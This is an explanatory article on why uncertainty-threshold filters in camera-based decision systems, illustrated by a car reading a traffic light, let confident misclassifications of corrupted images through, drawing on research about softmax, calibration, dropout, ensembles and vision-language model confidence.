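# Why filtering by uncertainty misses confident perception errors in vision-based decision systems

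## From camera image to decision: the parts of the system

A vision-based decision system chooses actions from camera images. In a common design, a learned perception model turns each image into probabilities over possible states of the world, such as the colour of a traffic light, and a planner picks an action using those probabilities and what the system already knew. Perception models make mistakes, especially on corrupted images (those degraded by noise, blur, weather, occlusion or similar faults). Many designers therefore put a filter between the perception model and the planner. For each image, the filter computes a number that should be high when the prediction is likely to be wrong, and it discards the prediction if the number exceeds a fixed limit.

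*Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) uses a self-driving car at a junction as its running example. The car should cross only if the light is green and no ambulance is coming, and it has a camera for the light and an audio sensor for the siren. Suppose, for illustration, that the light is red, but snow on the lamp and noise in the image lead the perception model to assign 98% probability to green. The filter accepts this prediction because its uncertainty is very low. The planner then receives strong evidence that the light is green when it is red.

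### The perception model and its softmax output

The perception model in this example is an image classifier, usually a deep neural network. Engineers train it on images with known labels. Given a new image, it computes one raw number for each class, which the literature calls a logit. Logits can take any value, so a function named softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

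pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the logit for class k and pₖ is the resulting probability. If the snowy image produces logits of 5.6 for green and 1.0 each for red and yellow, softmax gives about 98% for green and 1% for each of the others. The model's confidence is the probability of its top answer, which is 98% here.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding the same amount to all three changes nothing. The probabilities must also sum to one over the listed classes, so the classifier will divide 100% among red, yellow and green even when the picture contains no traffic light.

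### Three uncertainty scores

An uncertainty score reduces the model's output for one image to a single number. Schäfers and colleagues use three such scores.

The simplest uncertainty score is one minus the top probability, which is 0.02 for the snowy image. It equals the total probability the model assigns to all other answers. With three classes it cannot exceed two thirds, because the top probability is at least one third. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) proposed the top softmax probability as a baseline for detecting errors. It also reported the average top probability on misclassified images to show that this probability is misleading in isolation.

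Entropy takes the whole distribution into account:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same share. Two predictions can have the same top probability and different entropy. A split of 60%, 40% and 0% has an entropy of 0.97 bits, while 60%, 20% and 20% has 1.37, because the remaining 40% is divided between two colours instead of one. Entropy over three classes can also reach 1.58 bits, so the same limit has a different effect on each score. The snowy image has an entropy of 0.16, so an entropy filter with a limit of 0.1 would reject it, while a filter with the same limit on one minus the top probability would accept it. The entropy filter is stricter at that limit, but it would still accept a prediction with about 99% confidence. Both scores use only the softmax output of a single run.

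Monte Carlo dropout estimates uncertainty by passing the same image through a network many times. Dropout is a training technique that sets a random selection of the network's units to zero at each step, and engineers normally switch it off when training ends. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, so that each run has different units off. The system averages the outputs to get its prediction and uses their spread as the uncertainty. They argued that people misread softmax output as a measure of the model's certainty, when a network can produce a very high softmax value for an input far from its training data. In one test, they rotated a handwritten 1 in twelve steps and made 100 runs at each step. The predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 to 7, and the outputs varied widely between runs on the images classified as 5.

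Monte Carlo dropout measures disagreement among slightly different versions of one trained network. If all the versions make the same mistake, the uncertainty score stays low. How much the versions can differ depends on which layers use dropout. In the traffic-light classifier that Schäfers and colleagues trained, dropout acts on one 128-unit layer just before the output, so all the versions start from the same image features.

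Evidence is mixed on whether the spread grows for unfamiliar inputs. Gal and Ghahramani saw it grow when one of their networks extrapolated a record of atmospheric carbon dioxide past the training period. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) left a gap in the training data of a small regression problem (predicting a number) and compared dropout with two other Bayesian methods. The other methods became less certain inside the gap, but the spread from dropout stayed roughly constant across the whole range. These were toy problems, and an image classifier may behave differently, but a designer can't assume that the score will rise on an unfamiliar image.

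### The threshold filter

The threshold filter keeps the perception model's probabilities if the uncertainty score u is at or below a fixed limit ε. Otherwise, it replaces them with a uniform distribution, which at the junction gives each colour a probability of one third. Schäfers and colleagues set ε to 0.1 unless they state otherwise.

The same kind of filter has a longer history as selective classification, where a classifier may abstain instead of answering. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) describes it with a confidence score that must reach a threshold, which is equivalent to requiring low enough uncertainty. The filter's coverage is the share of predictions it accepts. Lowering ε can reduce coverage but never increase it.

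### The belief and the planner

A single image rarely gives a car enough information to decide what to do. The light may have been red a second ago, and the camera can't show whether an ambulance is around the corner. The standard mathematical model for acting on incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström described the general framework in 1965, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought techniques for it from operations research into artificial intelligence.

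In a POMDP the world is in some state that the system cannot see directly. At each step the system takes an action and collects a reward, which may be negative. The world then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and the system receives an observation that gives it some information about that state. In symbols, a POMDP is a list ⟨S, A, T, R, γ, b₀, Z, O⟩:

- S, A and Z are the sets of possible states, actions and observations. At the junction, a state consists of the colour of the light, the position of the car and whether an ambulance is coming.
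- T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.
- O(z | s) is the probability of observation z when the state is s.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
- b₀ is the probability distribution over states at the start.

Because the state is hidden, the system keeps a belief, b, a probability distribution over the possible current states. The belief summarises everything the system has observed and done so far. After each step, the system updates the belief by combining the previous belief, the expected effect of the last action and the new observation. The planner then chooses an action by applying a rule, called a policy, π, to the belief. The aim is to find a policy that maximises the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

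Camera images fit badly into this scheme, because O(z | s) would have to assign a probability to every picture the camera could take of a red light, including every pattern of snow. Schäfers and colleagues avoid this by using a perception model that goes in the other direction, from the image to probabilities over colours, and feeding those probabilities into the belief update. They also assume that the image depends only on the visual part of the state, here the colour of the light, and treat the siren as a separate observation.

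Designers filter so that the system can rely on its other sources when an image is uncertain. A uniform distribution favours no colour, so once an image is discarded, the belief depends on the earlier belief, the known behaviour of traffic lights and the remaining sensors. If the car clearly saw a red light a moment ago, its belief will remain mostly on red, because red lights usually stay red for a while. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) gave similar advice in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They argued that a self-driving car should rely more on other sensors when its detection network can't confidently tell whether there is an obstacle ahead, and that automated health care should pass control to a doctor when confidence is low.

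Discarding an image can make the car wait at a light that has already turned green. How well the car can decide without the image also depends on what its other sensors cover. The audio sensor at this junction provides no information about the colour of the light, so without the camera the car has only its earlier belief and its knowledge of how lights change.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

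The filter works only if the uncertainty score is high on the images that the model gets wrong. This requirement is different from accuracy and calibration, though the three are easy to confuse.

Accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Guo and colleagues give the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 each, of which 80 should be correct. Formally, a perfectly calibrated model satisfies

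P(prediction is correct | confidence = p) = p

for every p between 0 and 1. To measure how far a model departs from this, researchers sort its predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences with larger bins counting for more. The result is the expected calibration error. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found an error of 16.5%. The network's average confidence was well above its accuracy.

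Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one positive number, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 narrows the gaps between logits and flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below 1 sharpens them. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits labelled images held back from training. On the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling cut the calibration error to 1.3%. Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, proved that a higher temperature raises the entropy of the output. They also warn that if the held-back set is so small that the model makes no errors on it, the fit pushes the temperature towards zero and makes the model more overconfident.

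Guo and colleagues assume that the held-back images and the later ones come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted on clear images is therefore not guaranteed to work on snowy ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports earlier findings that both accuracy and calibration get worse when the data shift. Schäfers and colleagues arrived at a temperature of 0.961 for their traffic-light classifier. Because this is below 1, it slightly raises the confidence on every image, including the corrupted ones.

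The filter needs good ranking, meaning that right answers should receive lower uncertainty scores than wrong ones. Suppose two classifiers each get 80 of 100 images right. One gives a confidence of 80% on every image. It is perfectly calibrated but useless to a filter, which can only accept or reject all 100 predictions. The other gives 99% on its right answers and 95% on its wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated, yet a limit of 0.03 on one minus the top probability removes all 20 errors and keeps all 80 right answers. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) points out that calibration and ranking are independent requirements, and that a cut-off needs only ranking. Calibration compares averages, as *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) explains, and does not measure how well the score separates right predictions from wrong ones.

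Better calibration therefore does not necessarily give a better filter. Rabanser and Papernot tested this with three networks on CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling consistently improved calibration, but it barely narrowed the gap between the real filter and an ideal one that accepts all correct predictions before any wrong one. With more than two classes, it can slightly change how images rank by confidence, because softmax is not linear. In the junction example, a temperature of 2 would lower the confidence on the snowy image from 98% to 83%, so an uncertainty limit of 0.1 would reject it. The same limit would also reject every correct reading with the same logits, and raising it to recover those readings would let the snowy image through again.

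The central problem for systems that filter by uncertainty is that a corrupted image can produce a confident error, which is a wrong prediction with an uncertainty score low enough to pass the threshold filter. The system then uses that prediction as evidence when it updates its belief.

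## Why a model can be confident about an image it misreads

A corrupted image holds less information about the traffic light than a clear one. As the image gets worse, the perception model's probabilities often move towards one third for each colour, so the uncertainty score rises and the filter rejects the reading. But nothing in the way a standard classifier computes its probabilities, or learns to compute them, guarantees this.

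### Softmax has no answer for an unreadable image

Suppose one image produces logits of 12, 7.4 and 7.4 for green, red and yellow, and another produces −3, −7.6 and −7.6. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and green leads by 4.6 in both cases, so both images are classified as green with 98% probability. Low logits for every class might indicate that the second image resembles none of them, but softmax discards that information. A colour that fits the image badly can still get nearly all the probability if the other two fit worse.

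One remedy is to add a fourth class for images that show none of the three colours. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) built such a class in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*. They point out that an ordinary "none" class, which learns from examples, is not guaranteed to score highest on unfamiliar images. They therefore computed the extra class's logit from the squares of the network's internal features. When those features grow very large, their squares grow faster, so the extra class's logit becomes the largest. The proof covers only inputs extremely far from the training data. For unfamiliar images closer to it, the method still relies on a separate set of training examples.

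### Training rewards large gaps on clear images

Engineers usually train a classifier by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. If the correct colour's logit is ahead of the other two by a gap g, the loss on that image is

ln(1 + 2e⁻ᵍ)

For example, a gap of 2 gives a probability of 79% and a loss of 0.24, a gap of 4.6 gives a probability of 98% and a loss of 0.02, and a gap of 8 gives a probability of 99.9% and a loss of 0.0007. The loss shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the gap wider even on images the network already classifies correctly. Many engineers add weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which partly limits this widening.

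The loss is also computed only on the training images. If these are all clear photographs with one right label each, the loss never penalises high confidence on an unreadable image. The network's confidence on such an image is a by-product of what it learned from the clear ones.

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) tested what happens when the loss penalizes confidence on noise images. They made these images by smoothing random or shuffled pixels, then measured the average top probability that ordinary networks gave to them. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, averaged 82.5% on noise and 94.9% on real test photographs. They then trained the same kind of network with noise images as half of every batch, and rewarded it for giving all ten classes equal probability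 on those images. Its average on new noise images fell to 10.0%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its error rate on real photographs stayed at 8.87%. The network could therefore give low confidence to noise without becoming less accurate, but ordinary training did not reward it for doing so.

The effect varied across other unfamiliar images. On photographs of house numbers, the average top probability fell from 80.0% to 32.7%. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10 but show other kinds of object, it fell only from 76.4% to 76.1%.

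The ordinary networks also varied widely between data sets. One trained on handwritten digits averaged 99.1% confidence on real digits and only 46.3% on noise. A confidence threshold set to accept 95% of the real digits would have rejected nearly all the noise images. A threshold set the same way for the CIFAR-10 network would have accepted 82% of them. Confidence can therefore be an excellent warning in one system and a poor one in another, even when both use standard training. However, these images were pure noise, whereas a snowy picture of a traffic light still contains a traffic light.

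### Noise can push many images towards the same class

When noise covers a recognisable object, a classifier's errors often concentrate on a few classes. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how people and three networks classified the same photographs from 16 categories, degraded in twelve ways. Under strong uniform noise, which changes each pixel's brightness by a random amount, one of the networks, ResNet-152, answered "bottle" for almost every image. Under phase noise, which scrambles the alignment of the wave patterns that make up a picture, it favoured "dog" and "bird". People's answers remained spread roughly evenly across the 16 categories.

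*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) had earlier found the same collapse in two older networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The categories these networks favored did not match how common each category was in training, although guessing by those frequencies would be a sensible fallback when there is no usable signal.

Changes inside the network may explain this confidence. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Bao and colleagues on CLIP encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. In that work, the embeddings varied less as corruption became more severe, both within classes and between them. If the embeddings of red, yellow and green lights become nearly identical, the final layer will compute nearly the same logits for every light. Those logits can still favour one colour. If green's logit is 4.6 higher than each of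 the others, the model will classify every badly corrupted light as green with 98% confidence, whatever its actual colour.

*Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) reanalyses the human and network answers for the twelve degradations. For each pair of categories, it compares how often the first was mistaken for the second with how often the second was mistaken for the first. People showed some imbalance in 71% of pairs and networks in 54%, but those imbalances averaged 4 percentage points in people and 14 in networks. At the junction, such an imbalance could mean that the model often reads red as green but almost never reads green as red.

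Caglar and colleagues also tested 15 modern architectures, including vision transformers, and every family had stronger overall imbalances than people did. Training on degraded images reduced the size of the imbalances to the human level or below, but the errors were still spread across fewer pairs than people's were.

These comparisons cover only the networks' final answers. A filter could still work well if a network called every noisy image a bottle but gave each answer a low probability. Geirhos and colleagues checked this by measuring the entropy of the networks' probabilities at each level of distortion. Entropy, and so uncertainty, generally rose as the images got worse, as a filter requires. But for uniform noise, and for a set of distortions that displace parts of the picture, all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher levels. ResNet-152 did the same under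 strong blur. A designer who tested a filter only on mild and moderate noise would therefore overestimate how well it works.

Uncertainty can also rise when accuracy collapses. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025), a classifier designed to measure its own uncertainty read only 48% of handwritten digits correctly under Gaussian noise. Yet it gave the noisy digit the higher uncertainty score in about 93% of random pairs of one noisy and one clean digit. The score therefore detects noise well, but these figures don't show whether it can separate the noisy digits the classifier misread from the ones it read correctly.

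### Certainty far from the training data

Hein and colleagues also proved a theorem about why ReLU networks, which include many image classifiers, can be so confident on unfamiliar inputs. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. They proved that as all the values of almost any input are multiplied by a larger and larger number, the network's confidence in some class approaches 100%.

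The proof starts from the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole network does nothing except multiply, add and shift, so each logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant:

fₖ(x) = vₖ · x + aₖ

Here vₖ is a list of weights, one for each input value, and aₖ is a constant. Each pattern of on and off units has its own weights and constants and applies in its own region of the input space. The number of regions is finite, and each is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it.

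Multiplying an input x by a growing α moves it outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line can't leave a region and return to it later. Because there are finitely many, the line must eventually enter a last region and stay there. From then on the weights and constants no longer change, and the gap between class k and any other class l is

fₖ(αx) − fₗ(αx) = α(vₖ − vₗ) · x + (aₖ − aₗ)

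If class k has the largest vₖ · x, its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, while the constants stay the same size. As the lead grows without limit, softmax gives class k a probability that approaches 1. For example, with three colours, no constants, and a lead of 0.5α over each of the other two, confidence is 45% at α = 1, 79% at α = 4, 98.7% at α = 10 and 99.99% at α = 20.

The argument works only if one class has a strictly larger vₖ · x than all the others. Hein and colleagues assume that no two classes have identical weights in any region, which guarantees this for all but a negligible set of inputs. They call the assumption very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates it.

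Temperature scaling does not prevent the effect. Dividing every logit by 2 halves the top logit's lead, so α must be twice as large to reach the same confidence, but confidence still approaches 100% as α grows. Softmax alone does not cause the effect. Radial basis function networks also use softmax, but their logits depend on the distance to stored training examples, and Hein and colleagues proved that these networks assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from those examples.

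The theorem also doesn't apply to some modern networks. Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation, a step that rescales a layer's values to a standard range, keeps the logits bounded, so confidence can't come arbitrarily close to 100%. Transformers commonly use this step. The bound may still be loose enough to allow very high confidence, though. With three colours, a logit that leads the others by 10 already gives 99.99% confidence.

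The theorem does not directly apply to photographs, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so nobody can scale an image without limit. Snow, blur and sensor noise also don't multiply every pixel by the same number. The theorem shows that moving away from the training data does not in itself make a ReLU network less certain, but it can't be used to predict how confident a classifier will be about a snowy traffic light.

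To test whether the effect could occur within the valid range, Hein and colleagues took images of uniform random noise and looked for the smallest scaling factor α that raised confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for the handwritten-digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. They then moved every pixel value back into the valid range. Across four data sets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and capping the values at the maximum leaves about 88% of the colour values at that maximum, which gives a mostly white picture with coloured specks. A camera could in principle produce such a picture, but the experiment searched for a scale that would produce high confidence, so it provides little evidence of how often ordinary faults do the same.

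### Why repeated runs and ensembles can share the mistake

Because one network can be confidently wrong, a natural response is to compare the outputs of several. Monte Carlo dropout compares random variants of one network. An ensemble compares separately trained networks, usually with different random starting weights, and combines their outputs in the same way.

A common measure of disagreement is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged output minus the average entropy of the individual outputs. Suppose five networks classify the snowy red light. If three assign 98% probability to green and two assign 98% to red, the averaged output has an entropy of 1.04 bits and each individual output has 0.16, so the mutual information is 0.88 bits, which a filter would easily catch. If all five assign 98% to green, the average is the same as each individual output, so the mutual information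 is zero, its minimum, even though all five networks are wrong.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the theorem of Hein and colleagues to these methods. They considered four scores: top probability, variance between runs, entropy of the averaged output, and mutual information. Under conditions similar to those of the original theorem, every score settles at a fixed level as a single input value grows without limit, so the scores stop responding even as the input becomes stranger.

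The entropy of the averaged output depends on which classes the networks predict. In the limit, each network typically puts all its probability on one class. If all five networks predict green, the entropy is zero. If three predict green and two predict red, it stays at 0.97 bits, which is high enough to trigger most filters. An ensemble can therefore flag inputs that a single network would not, but only if its members extrapolate differently.

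Ulmer and Cinà saw this on a toy problem with two input values. Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble both produced large open areas of constant uncertainty. An ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ had much less of this constant uncertainty. Ulmer and Cinà suggest that dropout does worse than ensembles because its variants all stay close to one solution, while separately trained networks often find different ones. The caveat about bounded pixel values also applies here.

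Separately built networks can make the same mistake. Under heavy noise, AlexNet and GoogLeNet both classified practically every image as a bottle, and ResNet-152 did nearly the same in the later experiment. An ensemble of the three would have agreed on the wrong answer for most images. That agreement may have been partly coincidence, because *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* also reports that the preferred category usually differed between networks and between kinds of distortion. On other distortions, the same ensemble might have disagreed enough for the images to be flagged as uncertain.

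Newer models share weaknesses too. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 multimodal models (which handle both images and text) on 522 intuitive visual reasoning tasks and sorted 8,573 failures into eleven causes. Across tasks that at least five models failed, the median share of failing models that failed for the same cause was 80%. This is weaker evidence than a count of identical errors, because two models can misjudge the same feature of a picture and still give different answers. Still, it suggests that adding a second model from another company won't make the errors independent.

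### Vision-language models on degraded photographs

A system can also use a vision-language model for perception. The model takes an image and a question and writes an answer in text. The designer can get two confidence signals from it. One is stated confidence, a percentage that the model writes when prompted. The other is internal confidence, which comes from the probabilities the model computed for the words, or parts of words, in its answer.

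In *Know What You do Not Know* (April 2025), Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro tested the stated confidence of three models that have since been superseded: GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. They applied Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, each at five severities, to 36 images with easy questions, 29 with hard ones and 13 counting tasks. They checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

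On the easy questions, accuracy slipped as the images got worse, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable. Calibration error rose with severity for every model and every corruption, though only slightly for blur and compression. On the hard questions, the rise was clear for all three corruptions. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly identified a tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. With moderate noise added, it answered that there was nothing unusual on the sheep, again with 95% confidence.

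Stated confidence did sometimes fall when an image was degraded. When Borszukovszki and colleagues blurred a photograph of a bridge in Kyoto, Claude's answer changed to a lake in Italy and its confidence fell to as low as 60%. That was still too high for a wrong answer, but a filter could have used the drop. The models also sometimes refused to answer when an image was very bad, an option that softmax over three colours lacks. GPT-4 Vision refused most often on blurred images and had the lowest calibration error there. The models were less likely to refuse noisy images than blurred ones, and they sometimes mistook noisy photographs for pointillist paintings.

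Because these were commercial models, Borszukovszki and colleagues had no access to their internal probabilities. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared both signals on two small open models, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM. Ferdous tested the models on 100 food photographs, each with four possible names for the dish. Each photograph was used clean and degraded in six ways at three severities, which gave 19 conditions and 3,800 predictions across the two models. Internal confidence was the average probability of the pieces of text in the answer.

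Qwen2-VL's stated confidence barely varied, averaging between 87% and 90% in every condition. Ferdous measured each signal's usefulness as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Condition (Qwen2-VL) | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
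| Clean | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong JPEG compression | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Strong motion blur | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Some of these numbers are fragile because the model made so few errors. On clean images it made about one error in 100, so the contrast between 0.49 and 0.92 depends on where a single wrong answer ranked. The results for motion blur and loss of resolution are better evidence because they rest on seven or eight errors each, and in both cases the confidence intervals for the two signals do not overlap.

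Severe low light, which cut brightness to 15% and added noise, produced by far the most errors. Accuracy fell to 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while average stated confidence dropped by 3 percentage points and internal confidence by 6. Neither signal separated right answers from wrong ones well, and the interval for internal confidence included 0.5. Under the same low light, SmolVLM's accuracy fell from 97% to 42%, and its internal confidence scored 0.54 at separating right answers from wrong ones.

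The evidence for internal confidence was weaker overall for SmolVLM. Its score on clean images was 0.77, and several of its results were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. The model also almost never output a stated confidence. Ferdous piloted three prompts, and the best one produced a usable number in only one of five attempts.

Because the two signals differ, which one a designer filters on matters as much as where the threshold is set. A filter on Qwen2-VL's stated confidence would accept or reject nearly everything, because that number hardly changes. A filter on its internal confidence could remove many errors under mild and moderate degradation without extra computation, if the designer can access the model's probabilities. Neither filter would have helped much in severe low light. If severe underexposure is possible, Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image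 reaches the model.

Averaging the probabilities of the pieces of an answer can also hide doubt. Suppose the model splits the name of a dish into three pieces. It gives the first piece a probability of 40% and the other two 99% each, because the first piece nearly determines the rest. The average is 79%, although the model gave the full name a probability of only about 40%.

Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, which Borszukovszki and colleagues had suggested as a next step. A temperature of 0.50, fitted on clean images, cut the calibration error on those images from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same temperature raised the error from 0.650 to 0.756. The model was slightly underconfident on clean images, so the fitted temperature increased its confidence on every image, including those it could no longer read.

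Corruption can also shift a model's support from one answer to another without spreading it evenly across them. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tracked how support for the answer options changed as images got worse. On questions that a model had answered correctly with the clean image, support for the right answer fell, most of all under blur. On some questions that it had answered wrongly, support moved towards the right answer, and more so at higher severity. The paper treats these improvements as fluctuations, not real corrections. If degrading an image can move support in either direction, a high probability on one option is weak evidence that the model has read the image correctly.

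### Visual errors in current frontier models

The models in these corruption tests were small or old. The strongest current models make far fewer mistakes, but they still make visual ones. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in current multimodal models, using 2,876 image questions that are easy for people. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 elementary questions, some with images. In one, the model must count the mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Across all 18 models, visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with questions about text and symbols.

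Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one strong model had already failed, so the error rates do not carry over to everyday images. They also used ordinary pictures instead of corrupted ones, and measured consistency instead of confidence. Their results are still relevant to filters that look for disagreement. The five best models all scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time, including on close variants of the same question. Many of their errors therefore appeared on some tries but not others. Asking such a model the same question several times would expose some of these errors as disagreement, but would miss any that the model repeats every time.

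## What an uncertainty threshold can and cannot remove

A threshold filter rejects some wrong predictions and some right ones. How many errors get through depends on how often the model was wrong before filtering and how much more likely the filter is to accept a right prediction than a wrong one.

### How filtering changes the odds of error

Let e be the share of predictions that are wrong before filtering. Let w be the share of wrong predictions that the filter accepts, and r the share of right predictions that it accepts. Out of all images, a share e × w is then wrong and accepted, and a share (1 − e) × r is right and accepted. Coverage is the sum of these two shares. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of error among accepted predictions:

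odds of error after filtering = e / (1 − e) × w / r

The fraction e / (1 − e) is the odds of error before filtering, and w / r is the acceptance ratio. If the acceptance ratio is 1, the filter discards right and wrong predictions at the same rate, so it lowers coverage without lowering the error rate. The formula depends only on counts of predictions, so it holds for any uncertainty score and any limit.

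The table applies it to three cases with invented numbers, as an illustration.

| Illustration | Wrong before filtering | Wrong predictions accepted | Right predictions accepted | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 5% | 10% | 90% | 86% | 0.6% |
| Corrupted images | 60% | 50% | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| Corrupted images, good separation | 60% | 5% | 30% | 15% | 20% |

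On the clean images, the odds of error start at 1 to 19. Filtering multiplies them by the acceptance ratio, one ninth, which lowers them to 1 to 171, an error rate of about 0.6%. On the corrupted images, the odds start at 3 to 2 and the acceptance ratio is five sixths, so the odds fall only to 5 to 4. The filter discards almost half of these images but lowers the error rate from 60% to 56%.

Corruption here multiplied the starting odds of error by 28.5 and the acceptance ratio by 7.5, so the odds of error among accepted predictions are about 214 times those on clean images. The drop in accuracy alone would have made 14% of accepted predictions wrong, and the worse acceptance ratio alone would have made 4% wrong.

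In the last row of the table, the filter still separates right from wrong fairly well, accepting right predictions at six times the rate of wrong ones. But one in five accepted predictions is still wrong, and the planner gets no usable image 85% of the time. To reduce the error rate among accepted predictions to 1%, the filter would have to accept right predictions at about 150 times the rate of wrong ones on these images, compared with about five times on the clean images.

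Real models can suffer both kinds of damage at once, as Qwen2-VL did in Ferdous's test with severe low light.

An error rate averaged over all images can look tolerable and hide the problem. Suppose, again for illustration, that one image in ten is corrupted and the rest are clean, with the rates in the first two rows of the table. Overall, 4.2% of accepted predictions are wrong, and 87% of those errors come from the corrupted images. During a snowstorm, every image may be corrupted.

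The acceptance ratio can also exceed 1, in which case filtering raises the error rate. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) derives the same relation for systems that may abstain from answering a question. If the threshold removes a larger share of the correct answers than of the incorrect ones, the error rate among the remaining answers rises. According to the paper, this can happen, for example, when the later data differ greatly from the calibration data.

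Designers can often calculate the acceptance ratio at one threshold from published results. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), for example, uses FPR95, the share of wrong predictions that pass when the threshold is set to accept 95% of right ones. An FPR95 of 50% would mean an acceptance ratio of 0.53 (0.50/0.95), so the filter would roughly halve the odds of error. A reported FPR95 applies only to images like those in the test.

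### Why a stricter limit may not help

A designer who finds too many errors among the accepted predictions can lower the uncertainty limit. This reduces the acceptance rates of both right and wrong predictions, but it reduces the error rate among accepted predictions only if it removes a larger share of the wrong ones. For example, if the model classifies every badly corrupted image of a traffic light as green with 98% confidence, any limit will either accept all of these predictions or reject them all.

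*Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives the best possible score by treating filtering as a statistical test between two hypotheses, that the prediction is right and that it is wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for an image is its probability density among images predicted correctly, divided by its density among images predicted wrongly. For any chosen share of right predictions accepted, a filter based on this score accepts the fewest wrong ones, so it has the lowest possible acceptance ratio.

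Nobody knows these densities in practice, so every real score approximates them. Heng and Soh proved that the top softmax probability is as good as the ideal score if it equals the true chance of being right for each image. This condition is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which only requires confidence to match accuracy on average. If a calibrated model assigns 98% confidence to each of 100 images, it may get two wrong, and both may be the snowy ones.

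They also compared uncertainty scores on a mixture of ordinary ImageNet photographs and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur, weather and digital faults. Their measure is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for rejecting images at random. With a CLIP model, the top softmax probability gave 0.33, and the difference between the two largest logits gave 0.23. Combining that difference with a distance score lowered the result to 0.17. The distance score compares an image's internal features with those of training images that the model classified correctly and those it classified incorrectly. A better score therefore helps, but the best result was still well above 0, even though some of the test images were clean photographs.

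### The gap between a real filter and an ideal one

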